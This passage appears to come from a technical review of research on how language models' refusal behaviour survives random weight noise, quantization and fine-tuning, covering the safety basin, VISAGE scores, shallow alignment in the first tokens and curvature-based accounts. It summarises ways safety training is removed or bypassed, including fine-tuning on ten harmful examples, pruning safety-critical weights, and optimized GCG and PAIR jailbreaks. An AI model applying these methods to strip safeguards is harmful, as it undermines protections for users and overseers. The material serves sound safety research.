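The part ΔW μ is the same vector for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, keeping only this constant vector for each adapted matrix preserved 85% of LoRA's gain on average. Keeping only the rest preserved 61%, so either part alone can produce much of the improvement.

Gröger and colleagues also trained one constant vector per layer directly. Average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. Because the vectors are the same for every question, only the original weights can distinguish one question from another. This suggests that adaptation mostly selects abilities the model already has.

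Two further tests show the limits of this idea. When Llama-3.2-3B had to count vowels and give the remainder after division by 3, a constant vector left it near chance, at 37%, while a large LoRA reached 55%. A simple probe of the original model's activations couldn't recover the answer either, so the model probably lacked the ability. But constant vectors averaged 80% on a letter cipher with an arbitrary key. The models could only have learned the key during adaptation, so a constant vector can also add some new information.

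On this account, random noise produces an expert when it happens to push the model into a state where it uses an existing ability. To test how often this happens, Gröger and colleagues made 300 noisy copies of each model at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on a small selection set, and retested them on 64 new items. They counted a copy as an expert if it gained at least 10 percentage points over the original and still wrote fluently.

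On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the retested copies qualified. They retested only the best copies, so this share isn't a solution density. It was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 12% for Qwen3.6-27B, and at most 3% for ten of the models, so size alone doesn't predict where noise produces experts.

Noise was much less successful at producing a particular behavior. Gröger and colleagues tested nine behaviors, including answering in French, writing like a pirate, using bullet points and copying the input. Only 1.3% of the retested copies qualified as experts, and experts appeared in 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behavior. No noisy copy became an expert at answering in French, although a trained constant vector made the models answer in French more often. So a random search can miss a behavior that a trained change brings out.

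Models with nearby weights score differently on particular tasks, and some of those differences persist on new questions. It is still unclear whether adding noise to the weights uncovers distinct specialists or slightly shifts the balance among answers, formats and methods that the original model already uses. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these two effects, since both would raise them.

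None of these studies measured refusal or any other safety behavior. Gan and Isola suggest there may also be thickets of personalities, but they didn't test this. The low success rate for French or pirate speech is a poor guide to whether refusal survives random noise, because noise could weaken refusal just by disrupting it, without producing a specific new behavior.

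## Does refusal survive random changes to the weights?

Refusal usually survives small random changes to a model's weights, at least on plainly harmful requests. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this in four open-weight chat models and called the region where refusal survives the "safety basin". The model's behavior is much less stable under the same kind of noise on prompts that it only just refuses or only just answers.

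### Measuring the basin

Peng and colleagues draw a random Gaussian direction d and rescale its part in each layer i to the size of that layer's weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

They then test the model at θ + αd̂ for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, for example, every layer changes by 10% of its own size. Scaling the noise by layer is a coarser version of the filter normalization described in the first section, which rescales the noise for each neuron separately.

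The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. At each value of α, each model answered the first 80 prompts of AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful requests, such as one for a tutorial on making and spreading viruses. The models always chose the most likely next token. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase, and as a successful attack otherwise.

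Near α = 0, the attack success rate stayed as low as in the original model. Further out, it jumped almost at once to nearly 100%. Each axis was divided into 20 intervals of 0.05, so the plots can't show how steep the jump is within an interval. The basin, the region where the rate stays low, differed in width and depth between models, and was wider for Llama-2-13B-chat than for the 7B version.

Keyword matching exaggerates the collapse at the far edge. At α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, Llama 2 wrote broken strings of words, which counted as successful attacks because they contained no refusal. Matching can also make a model look safer than it is. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, sometimes just repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and this was counted as refusal. The basin shape also appeared when Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify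 answers as safe or unsafe, so it doesn't depend on keywords alone. It appeared again with a second set of prompts, based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.

The model can also stop refusing while it still works. On ordinary questions, Llama 2's text stayed fluent until α went beyond about 0.4 in either direction. In the sample answers at α = −0.25, it gave virus-writing instructions in good English and correctly solved a word problem about a company's spending. At α = 0.25, it refused the virus request, but its answer to the word problem was confused. These are single answers along one direction, but they show that a random change can remove refusal and leave other abilities usable, though this change is large, a quarter of the size of every layer.

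### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues define a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], counting only points where S(α) < S_max

Here S(α) is the attack success rate, S_max is 100, and E is the average over values of α drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers average the score over three random directions because, in a test with eight, the average over the first three was close to the average over all eight.

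Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32, so its average attack success rate over the counted points was 14.7%, although the unchanged model answered only one of AdvBench's 520 requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 90.40 with Llama 2's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message), and Mistral scored 82.04. Vicuna scored 77.37 in one comparison and 73.26 in another, so small differences in the score mean little. Without noise, all four models looked almost equally safe, answering between 0.2% and 2.5% of the 520 requests.

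The condition in the formula leaves out points of complete failure. If one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1, another does so up to α = 0.4, and both fail completely beyond that, both score 100. Peng and colleagues therefore describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest separate measures of width.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, computed VISAGE with 100 random directions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.7, but they set the range of α separately for each model, so these scores don't show which basin is larger. Comparing scores within one model is safer. After fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen everyday instructions, Qwen's score fell to 57.0, because the average attack success rate over the counted neighbors rose from 21.5% to 43.0%. Qwen's own attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, so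 testing only the fine-tuned model would miss much of the change around it.

The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt from the earlier Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 lowered its VISAGE score from 74.11 to 20.78, while replacing it with Llama 2's prompt raised the score to 85.66. When Peng and colleagues removed Vicuna's system prompt, the trained model was less safe than its neighbors on both sides along the random direction. Safety training had therefore not found the safest nearby weights for use without a system prompt.

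### Jailbreaks that fail on a nearby model

Peng and colleagues also tested jailbreaks that earlier attacks had optimized against a particular model. Some came from GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and others from PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Adding slight noise to the weights stopped many of these prompts from working on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. The Llama 2 result is based on very few prompts, since the public collection held six that had jailbroken it and only four of them worked in this experiment.

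This is clear evidence that behavior on extreme inputs changes close to a trained model, even where refusal of plain requests looks flat. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Let m be the model's margin on a prompt, meaning the score for refusing minus the score for complying. To first order, Gaussian noise in the weights shifts the margin by a Gaussian amount with some standard deviation s, which grows in proportion to the noise. A noisy copy then complies with probability

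P(comply) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is five times s, about 3 copies in 10 million comply. If m equals s, 16% do. An optimizer that stops as soon as its jailbreak works may leave the margin only just negative, say at −0.2s, and then 42% of noisy copies refuse a prompt that the original answers.

By the same reasoning, some prompts that the original model only just refuses should succeed on a slightly different copy. But under the formula, the chance of compliance never exceeds one half for a prompt that the original refuses. The jump to nearly 100% compliance at the basin's edge must therefore involve larger, nonlinear damage, including broken text that keyword matching counts as compliance.

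Peng and colleagues mention a naive defense, which is to add noise to the weights before each answer. They point out that an attacker can counter this by optimizing a prompt against several noisy copies at once.

### Are basins special to safety?

When Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on algebra, history and foreign policy, its scores changed gradually with the noise and followed a different curve in each subject. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an earlier version of the basin study discussed in the first section, they find basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety.

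In their account, pretraining creates a basin of basic capability, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins within it for specific skills. A random change to the weights can then move a model out of the safety basin but leave it in the basic capability basin. Llama 2's answers at α = −0.25 are consistent with this account.

How the researchers score a model affects whether they see a basin. As the first section explained, right-or-wrong grading can look flat while likelihoods change smoothly. Keyword matching also gives a yes-or-no result, and Peng and colleagues' models always chose the most likely token, so the margin by which a model favors refusal could shrink steadily without changing its measured refusal rate. A flat basin floor therefore doesn't show how close the model's answers are to changing.

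The basins were also wider in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, consistent with the wider basin that Peng and colleagues saw in Llama 2 13B. Larger models can therefore tolerate more noise per weight before they fail.

Chen and colleagues moved the model's weights the same distance in random directions, fine-tuning directions and worst-case directions. In random directions, the scores stayed level and then collapsed. In the worst-case direction, they dropped sharply at the start. As the distances in the first section showed, training can also remove refusal with a much smaller change to the weights than the random noise refusal survives.

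### What 44 random directions can prove

Chen and colleagues state with 99% confidence that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight leaves safety intact in more than 90% of random directions.

Such a claim needs surprisingly few tests. Suppose a researcher tries n random directions and safety survives in all of them. If at least 10% of directions were harmful, the chance of this result would be at most 0.9ⁿ. The researcher therefore needs

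0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.9) ≈ 43.7

and 44 directions without a failure are enough. Chen and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which allots only half of the 1% error to this side, and that raises the number to 51.

After 44 clean tests, as many as one direction in ten could still be harmful. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million are harmful would take about 4.6 million clean tests. Even that many tests would not rule out a harmful direction that an attacker picks by optimization. Random sampling would almost certainly miss that direction and anything much like it, because in a model with 7 billion weights, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with any given direction is below one in 10 to the power of 152,000.

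The noise scale in the claim is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' other measurements. Safety there stayed exactly flat only up to a scale of 0.001, and the coding score fell from 0.45 at 0.005 to zero at 0.006. At 0.01, then, a model might still refuse but be unable to code, in which case it would no longer perform as well as the original.

### Why do task scores change inside a flat basin?

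The random noise in the previous section often raised or lowered a model's score on a task, which seems to conflict with a flat basin. A difference in noise strength doesn't readily explain this, because the noise scales overlap. Gan and Isola used a scale of 0.005 to measure how many noisy copies improve, and 0.001 to 0.003 to build their voting method. Chen and colleagues' tests covered the same range.

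Dividing one of these noise scales by the typical (root-mean-square) size of a layer's weights gives Peng and colleagues' α for that layer. If that size is 0.02, a scale of 0.005 corresponds to α = 0.25, and a scale of 0.01 to α = 0.5, the level at which Llama 2 wrote only broken text. The typical size differs between layers and models, so the same scale can damage one model much more than another.

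More of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied what happens to a typical neighbor, while Gan and Isola looked for the best ones. Suppose that on a 200-question test, adding a little noise to the weights makes the model equally likely to get each of 20 questions right or wrong. The average copy scores the same as before, so a plot of the average is flat, but the best of 1,000 copies would typically get about 7 more questions right than average, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck and disappears on new questions.

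Peng and colleagues' data contain both patterns. Llama 2's refusals had a flat basin, but its algebra score was highest at α = 0.2 and its foreign policy score at α = 0.15. The algebra and foreign policy tests are short and multiple-choice, so these peaks may be due to chance.

Whether refusal survives noise probably depends most on the difficulty of the prompts. A safety-trained model refuses a blunt request for a virus tutorial by a wide margin, so noise seldom changes the result. Many questions in mathematics or programming are close calls, where a different choice of word or method decides the answer. The optimized jailbreaks are similarly close calls for refusal, and noise had a strong effect on them. Dufour and colleagues dispute whether the gains on tasks come from experts hidden in the weights. They attribute the gains to small shifts in the scores of output tokens, which would also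 change close calls first.

Chen and colleagues found wider basins around larger models. This supports the idea, raised in the previous section, that noise helps large models more often partly because it damages them less.

Another reason noise rarely switches refusal off may be that it mostly pushes activations in directions unrelated to refusal. Gröger and colleagues compared trained LoRA updates with random ones for behaviors such as answering in French. Like a trained update, a random update pushed different inputs in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.66 between the push on each input and the average push. But that average push had a cosine of only 0.07 with the push that training found for the behavior. Earlier experiments on identically trained models found that removing one direction from a model's activations weakens refusal. If random weight changes are as poorly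 aligned with that direction, most of their push would leave refusal intact, but Gröger and colleagues did not test this.

None of these studies searched for the noisy copies that refuse least. Gan and Isola did a similar search, but for the copies that solve the most problems. So even when the average attack success rate is low, a few copies among thousands could be much less safe, particularly on borderline requests.

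### Newer tests with stricter judges

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of Peng and colleagues' four models, on HarmBench, a more varied set of harmful requests. They scored every answer in three ways. HarmBench's own classifier judges whether the answer does the harmful thing requested, Llama Guard 3 judges whether it is unsafe, and the third method checks whether it begins with a stock refusal. The last three columns of the table give the attack success rate by each method:

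| Change to the weights | Perplexity | Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weakest noise | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Medium noise | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Strongest noise | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

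Every level of noise raised the attack success rate by every measure. But even the weakest noise tested raised perplexity by a quarter and lowered accuracy by three points, so there could still be a range of weaker noise that leaves the attack success rate unchanged. The rise under the weakest noise tested is also small, about 12 extra answers if the test has 300 prompts, HarmBench's usual number outside its copyright tests.

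Before any noise was added, the model already answered 8% to 13% of HarmBench's requests in this test, compared with 0.4% of AdvBench's in Peng and colleagues' test. Part of that gap may come from the system prompt. More of HarmBench's requests probably lie near the line between refusing and complying, where the margin formula predicts that noise has the most effect.

The size of the measured effect depends on the judge. Under the strongest noise, the rate rose by 6 points according to HarmBench's classifier but by 15 points according to keyword matching for stock refusals. Keyword matching probably overstates the danger of heavy noise, because a model that has lost fluency may fail to refuse without giving any useful help, and only a judge that evaluates the answer's content can detect this.

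These 2026 tests use better judges and more directions than the original ones, but their models are still small. Bach and colleagues and Liu and colleagues added noise to the weights of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion weights. The claim that the much larger open-weight models of late 2026 have a wide safety basin is extrapolated from the trend with model size.

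Rounding weights to 4 bits, a routine way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware, barely affected perplexity but roughly doubled the attack success rate by HarmBench's classifier, to a level above that of the strongest noise. This result, in the last row of the table, is the most troubling for anyone who relies on the safety basin. Rounding errors depend on the weights, so they are not random directions like those used to measure the basin. Two changed models can do equally well on ordinary text and still differ in how often they refuse, and a basin measured with Gaussian noise gives no guarantee for a change that has a pattern.

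## Why does a little fine-tuning remove refusal?

Refusal usually survives random noise in the weights, but fine-tuning on a small amount of data can remove most of it, even if the data is harmless. Researchers have known this since 2023 but still disagree about the cause.

### From ten harmful examples to everyday instructions

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning:

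| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Everyday instructions (Dolly) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. None of the harmful examples appeared among the test requests, so the models had generalized from a few examples to many kinds of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions weakened refusals less. In both models, it affected refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals.

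Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on 100 everyday instructions. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. It lowered the rate to 0% in some copies of the models, but the same fine-tuning then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

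The damage a dataset does also depends on the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 school math problems raised the average harmfulness rating of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rating rose only from 1.11 to 1.38.

Fraser and colleagues found one exception in 2025, when GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after they fine-tuned it on everyday instructions through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI had probably added safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether these changed the weights or only filtered the answers. The open-weight models in these newer studies have at most 8 billion weights, so it is less certain how easily much larger models lose refusal.

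Fraser and colleagues also had a small Llama model answer the everyday questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage than the original answers, so the process of fine-tuning is not harmful in itself. A likely reason is that a model's own answers give it little to learn. If the model draws an answer y at random from its own distribution p, the expected gradient is exactly zero:

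E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

At first, then, only sampling noise moves the weights. Answers that someone else wrote pull the weights in a consistent direction.

### Do the new weights fit as well as the old ones?

The weights without refusal are clearly close to the original ones. Chen and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by a distance of 0.071. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, that is only about 1/24,000 of the length of the weight vector.

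Benchmark scores are less clear. Guo and colleagues tested their models on general knowledge (MMLU), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and easy science questions (ARC-Easy). These are some of their results with everyday instructions:

| Model and training | Attack success rate | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights, 100 examples | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% | 83.7% → 75.3% | 82.2% → 70.4% |
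| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights, 100 examples | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% | 85.9% → 85.2% | 81.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 6.2% → 44.8% | 68.6% → 65.3% | 83.7% → 86.2% | 82.2% → 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training, LoRA, 100 examples | 0% → 24.5% | 66.5% → 67.5% | 85.5% → 87.0% | 79.7% → 83.7% |

In the first row, the model lost almost 14 points on MMLU, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. The last row is better evidence of hidden behavior, because the model answered a quarter of the harmful requests while all three benchmark scores rose.

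Two models can learn a new task about equally well and differ greatly in refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, once in the ordinary way and once with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of each answer. The ordinary version scored 51.7 for its summaries and had an attack success rate of 23.4%, while the penalized version scored 50.1 and had a rate of 3.2%. On a task of writing database queries, the two versions scored 99.1 and 98.5, with attack success rates of 15.4% and 3.2%. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B didn't show this large difference in refusal, as its attack success rate stayed below 3% with or without the penalty.

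Losing refusal must raise the loss on the original safety data, but those examples are too rare to raise the average training loss much, as the first section explained. The rise is even smaller if only the start of each refusal becomes unlikely. Suppose a refusal is 325 tokens long, the probability of its first token falls from 98.5% to 12.1%, and the rest stays as likely as before once the refusal has begun. The loss on the first token rises by ln(0.985/0.121) ≈ 2.1, but the average over the refusal rises by only about 0.0065. If one training example in a thousand is such a refusal, and all examples are equally long, the average over all the data rises by about 0.0000065.

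A model like this would stay in the low-loss region under almost any threshold on average loss. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much of a refusal the fine-tuning changes.

### Does refusal depend on only a few weights?

Refusal might be fragile because only a small part of the network produces it. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributes to refusals and to ordinary answers. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but had little effect on ordinary answers. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The result was similar for components of the weight matrices, about 2.5% of which were critical to safety.

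This is a small share, but it still amounts to about 200 million weights in a model with 7 billion. The result shows that refusal can be removed separately from other abilities, but fine-tuning may remove it by changing different weights.

Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights they had identified and fine-tuning the rest. Refusal survived only minor fine-tuning, so training can remove it without changing those weights. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also disputes that safety has its own linear subspace.

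### The first few words of an answer

Another explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the answer. Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe. If fine-tuning raises the first factor back to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.81, even though the second factor hasn't changed.

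Qi et al. (2024) compared the probabilities that base and safety-trained models assign to harmful answers, and found that they differed most over the first few tokens. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version begin its answers with a similar apology, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same change to the base version of Gemma 7B reduced the share from 85.4% to 1.0%. This shows that even before safety training, a model can continue a refusal that someone else has started.

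Fine-tuning on harmful examples most changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its response, since these had the highest loss and the largest gradients. Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In a separate test, harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to only 4.6% with a penalty on changes to the first five tokens, compared with 88.9% without it. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter, because the penalty directly limited how much training could change them and refusal mostly survived.

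Why would safety training change so little beyond the opening? Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace it to the way language models continue text. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already expects the refusal to continue, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output scores has a length of at most

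√2 · (1 − p)

This limit is about 1.27 at p = 0.1 and about 0.014 at p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a related bound for base models that are almost certain of every token after some point.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe the later values as around 0.5, where the limit on the gradient is still 0.71. The later tokens should therefore contribute less to training than the first ones, but their contribution should not be negligible.

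The same reasoning may explain why fine-tuning on everyday instructions weakens refusal. The answers in such datasets nearly always comply, so training on them makes the model more likely to begin its answers by complying. Gröger and colleagues replaced LoRA with constant vectors and found that much of what fine-tuning adds can be a push that is the same for every input. A push toward complying could then also affect harmful requests, even though the data contains none.

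Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on safety data in planned stages suppressed unsafe text much further into the answer. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average over three models. Qi and colleagues also deepened safety training, by teaching Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The model then lost less safety from ordinary fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still break its safety training.

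### How curvature could bend training toward unsafe weights

Springer and colleagues start from a puzzle about geometry. If updates for unrelated tasks behave like random ones, they should put very little of their length along the few directions that matter for refusal. With a sensitive subspace of d dimensions in a model with n weights, the share of the squared length is about

d/n

Fine-tuning on math problems often weakens refusal, even though a random update of the same size should barely affect it. If a model has 7 billion weights and refusal is sensitive to 1,000 directions, a random update has on average only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

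Their answer is that training follows a curved path. They model it as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

Even if g has no component in the sensitive subspace, H g may have one. If it does, the weights drift into the subspace in proportion to t². Near a minimum, the damage to safety grows with the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time early on therefore multiplies the damage by 2⁴ = 16.

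A model with two weights makes this concrete. Let refusal depend only on the weight s, with a safety loss of ½λs², and let the fine-tuning loss be −w − cws. Both weights start at zero. At that point, the gradient doesn't involve s at all, so the first small step changes only w. But once w has grown, changing s also lowers the fine-tuning loss. For small t, we get

w ≈ t,  s ≈ ½ c t²,  safety loss ≈ ⅛ λ c² t⁴

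The constant c measures how strongly the two weights interact in the new task. If c is zero, s never changes and refusal is unaffected.

The general argument needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- The safety loss is sharply curved in a few directions and almost flat in the rest.
- The fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component along the sharply curved directions.
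- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights toward those directions.

They conclude that damage to safety is inevitable under these conditions, but the third condition already includes a push in the dangerous direction. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular dataset produces such a push. The second condition probably fails for harmful examples, which train directly against refusal. In that case, the drift grows in proportion to time t and the damage in proportion to t², so doubling the time quadruples the damage.

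The main proof also assumes that the original model is optimal for safety, meaning its answers already match the ideal distribution exactly. This removes any first-order change in the safety loss. Real models are not optimal, since attacks initially succeed 6% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 7% on Qwen2.5. An appendix assumes only that the safety loss near the starting point rises at least as fast as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from a cubic error.

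That error leaves a gap in the proof. It can grow as t³, which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01). Once we subtract the error, the lower bound may be negative, and then it guarantees no damage. The example with two weights avoids this problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The proof therefore doesn't fully establish the factor of 16, which is best read as a prediction about the leading term.

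The experiments test other parts of the theory. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. They found most of the curvature in a few directions, as the first condition requires. Next, they fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score,

overlap = uᵀFu

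where u is a compressed version of the change in the weights and F is the estimated Fisher matrix. When they trained all the weights, this score was higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary data. One set of everyday instructions, which earlier researchers had selected because it damages safety, was an exception. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly separate the datasets.

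These results support the idea that damage depends on where the weights move. But the score uses only the total change after training, so it can't show whether the weights started out in a safe direction and then curved into a dangerous one. Springer and colleagues did not measure how drift or damage grows over time, and they say that calculating the relevant curvature takes too much computation.

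The attack success rates that Qi and colleagues measured during training can't test the t⁴ prediction either. The rate rose by 20.9 percentage points after two steps and by 74.9 after four, about 3.6 times as much. Under t⁴ growth, the second rise would be 16 times the first, which was impossible because the rate can't exceed 100%. They also trained on harmful examples, to which the t⁴ argument probably doesn't apply.

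### Refusal as a routing problem

Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their view, a model learns during pretraining to recognize harmful content, and safety training teaches its late layers to turn that recognition into a refusal, a step they call routing. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions disrupts the routing but leaves most of the recognition in place.

Refusal is easy to restore after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Beginning every answer with a fixed apology, without changing the weights, also lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama 3.1 and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. An apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must still have had much of what it needed to refuse. The apology's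 effect also fits the explanation based on the first few words.

The researchers then converted the activations after each layer into scores for the next token, and compared the scores of refusing words with those of complying words. In the safety-trained model, the refusing words scored higher by the last layers. After fine-tuning, their scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of complying words rose earlier and ended up higher.

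In another test, Guo and colleagues copied the activations after the last layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the difference between refusing and complying scores. They conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change, but the test would succeed almost regardless of where the damage occurred. The model computes the next token's scores from those activations using only a normalization and one matrix, so copying them also carries over the effects of every earlier layer. The return of refusal after a few examples is better evidence for routing.

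### Do the two accounts measure the same curvature?

The two explanations rest on different measurements of curvature, so they can both be true. Springer and colleagues describe safety as sharply curved, which concerns how curvature is distributed over directions within one model. Guo and colleagues compare the size of safety curvature before and after safety training, and find that training makes it about a hundred times smaller in most layers. If the curvature in two directions falls from 100 and 1 to 1 and 0.01, the model becomes flatter, but the first direction is still a hundred times as sharp as the second. Guo and colleagues also find that safety curvature is concentrated. In their baseline model, the sharpest directions held 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science questions.

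Part of the flattening may reflect the model's growing confidence in its refusals. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the squared gradients of refusals, and gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain. If the probability of a typical refusing token rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the limit on its gradient becomes ten times smaller, and the limit on its squared gradient a hundred times smaller. They measured curvature on requests from the same dataset they had used for safety training, so the model had probably become very confident in refusing them.

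After fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions, the safety curvature in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues treat this rise as the mechanism that breaks refusal. But an 11.2-fold rise in squared gradients means the gradients grew about 3.3-fold, which could also happen because refusals had become less likely. The sharper curvature might then be a result of losing refusal, not its cause. This alone would not explain why curvature rose in the last layers while the middle layers became even flatter.

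The accounts still conflict. The damage in Springer and colleagues' formula is proportional to the curvature λ, so the same drift should do a hundredth of the damage to a model with a hundredth of the curvature. Their argument also depends on the sensitive directions and their curvature changing little near the original weights. If the curvature in the last layer rises elevenfold during a short fine-tuning run, a formula based on the original model may badly underestimate the damage.

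On another point, Guo and colleagues' results agree with those of Springer and colleagues. Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusal on a few ordinary examples whose gradients conflict with safety, so Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the examples with the least conflict. Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on these examples still had an attack success rate between 52.7% and 70.6%, depending on the method and the earlier safety training, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. A fine-tuning direction that looks relatively safe at the start can therefore still lead to weights that don't refuse, as the theory of curved paths predicts. However, the examples with the least conflict in a dataset may still conflict substantially with safety, which weakens this evidence for the theory.

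There is also an alternative to the claim that the model's recognition of harm stays intact. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked a small set of directions linked to refusal in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. As fine-tuning progressed, harmful requests activated these directions less and less, the directions rotated away from their original positions, and the attack success rate rose.

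Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning damages the internal structure behind refusal, whereas Guo and colleagues conclude that most of it survives. The difference may come from the data, since harmful examples, unlike everyday instructions, directly train the model not to refuse. It may also come from the measurements, because a refusal signal can weaken or rotate yet stay strong enough for a few safety examples to restore its effect.

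## Why can narrow fine-tuning change behavior in unrelated areas?

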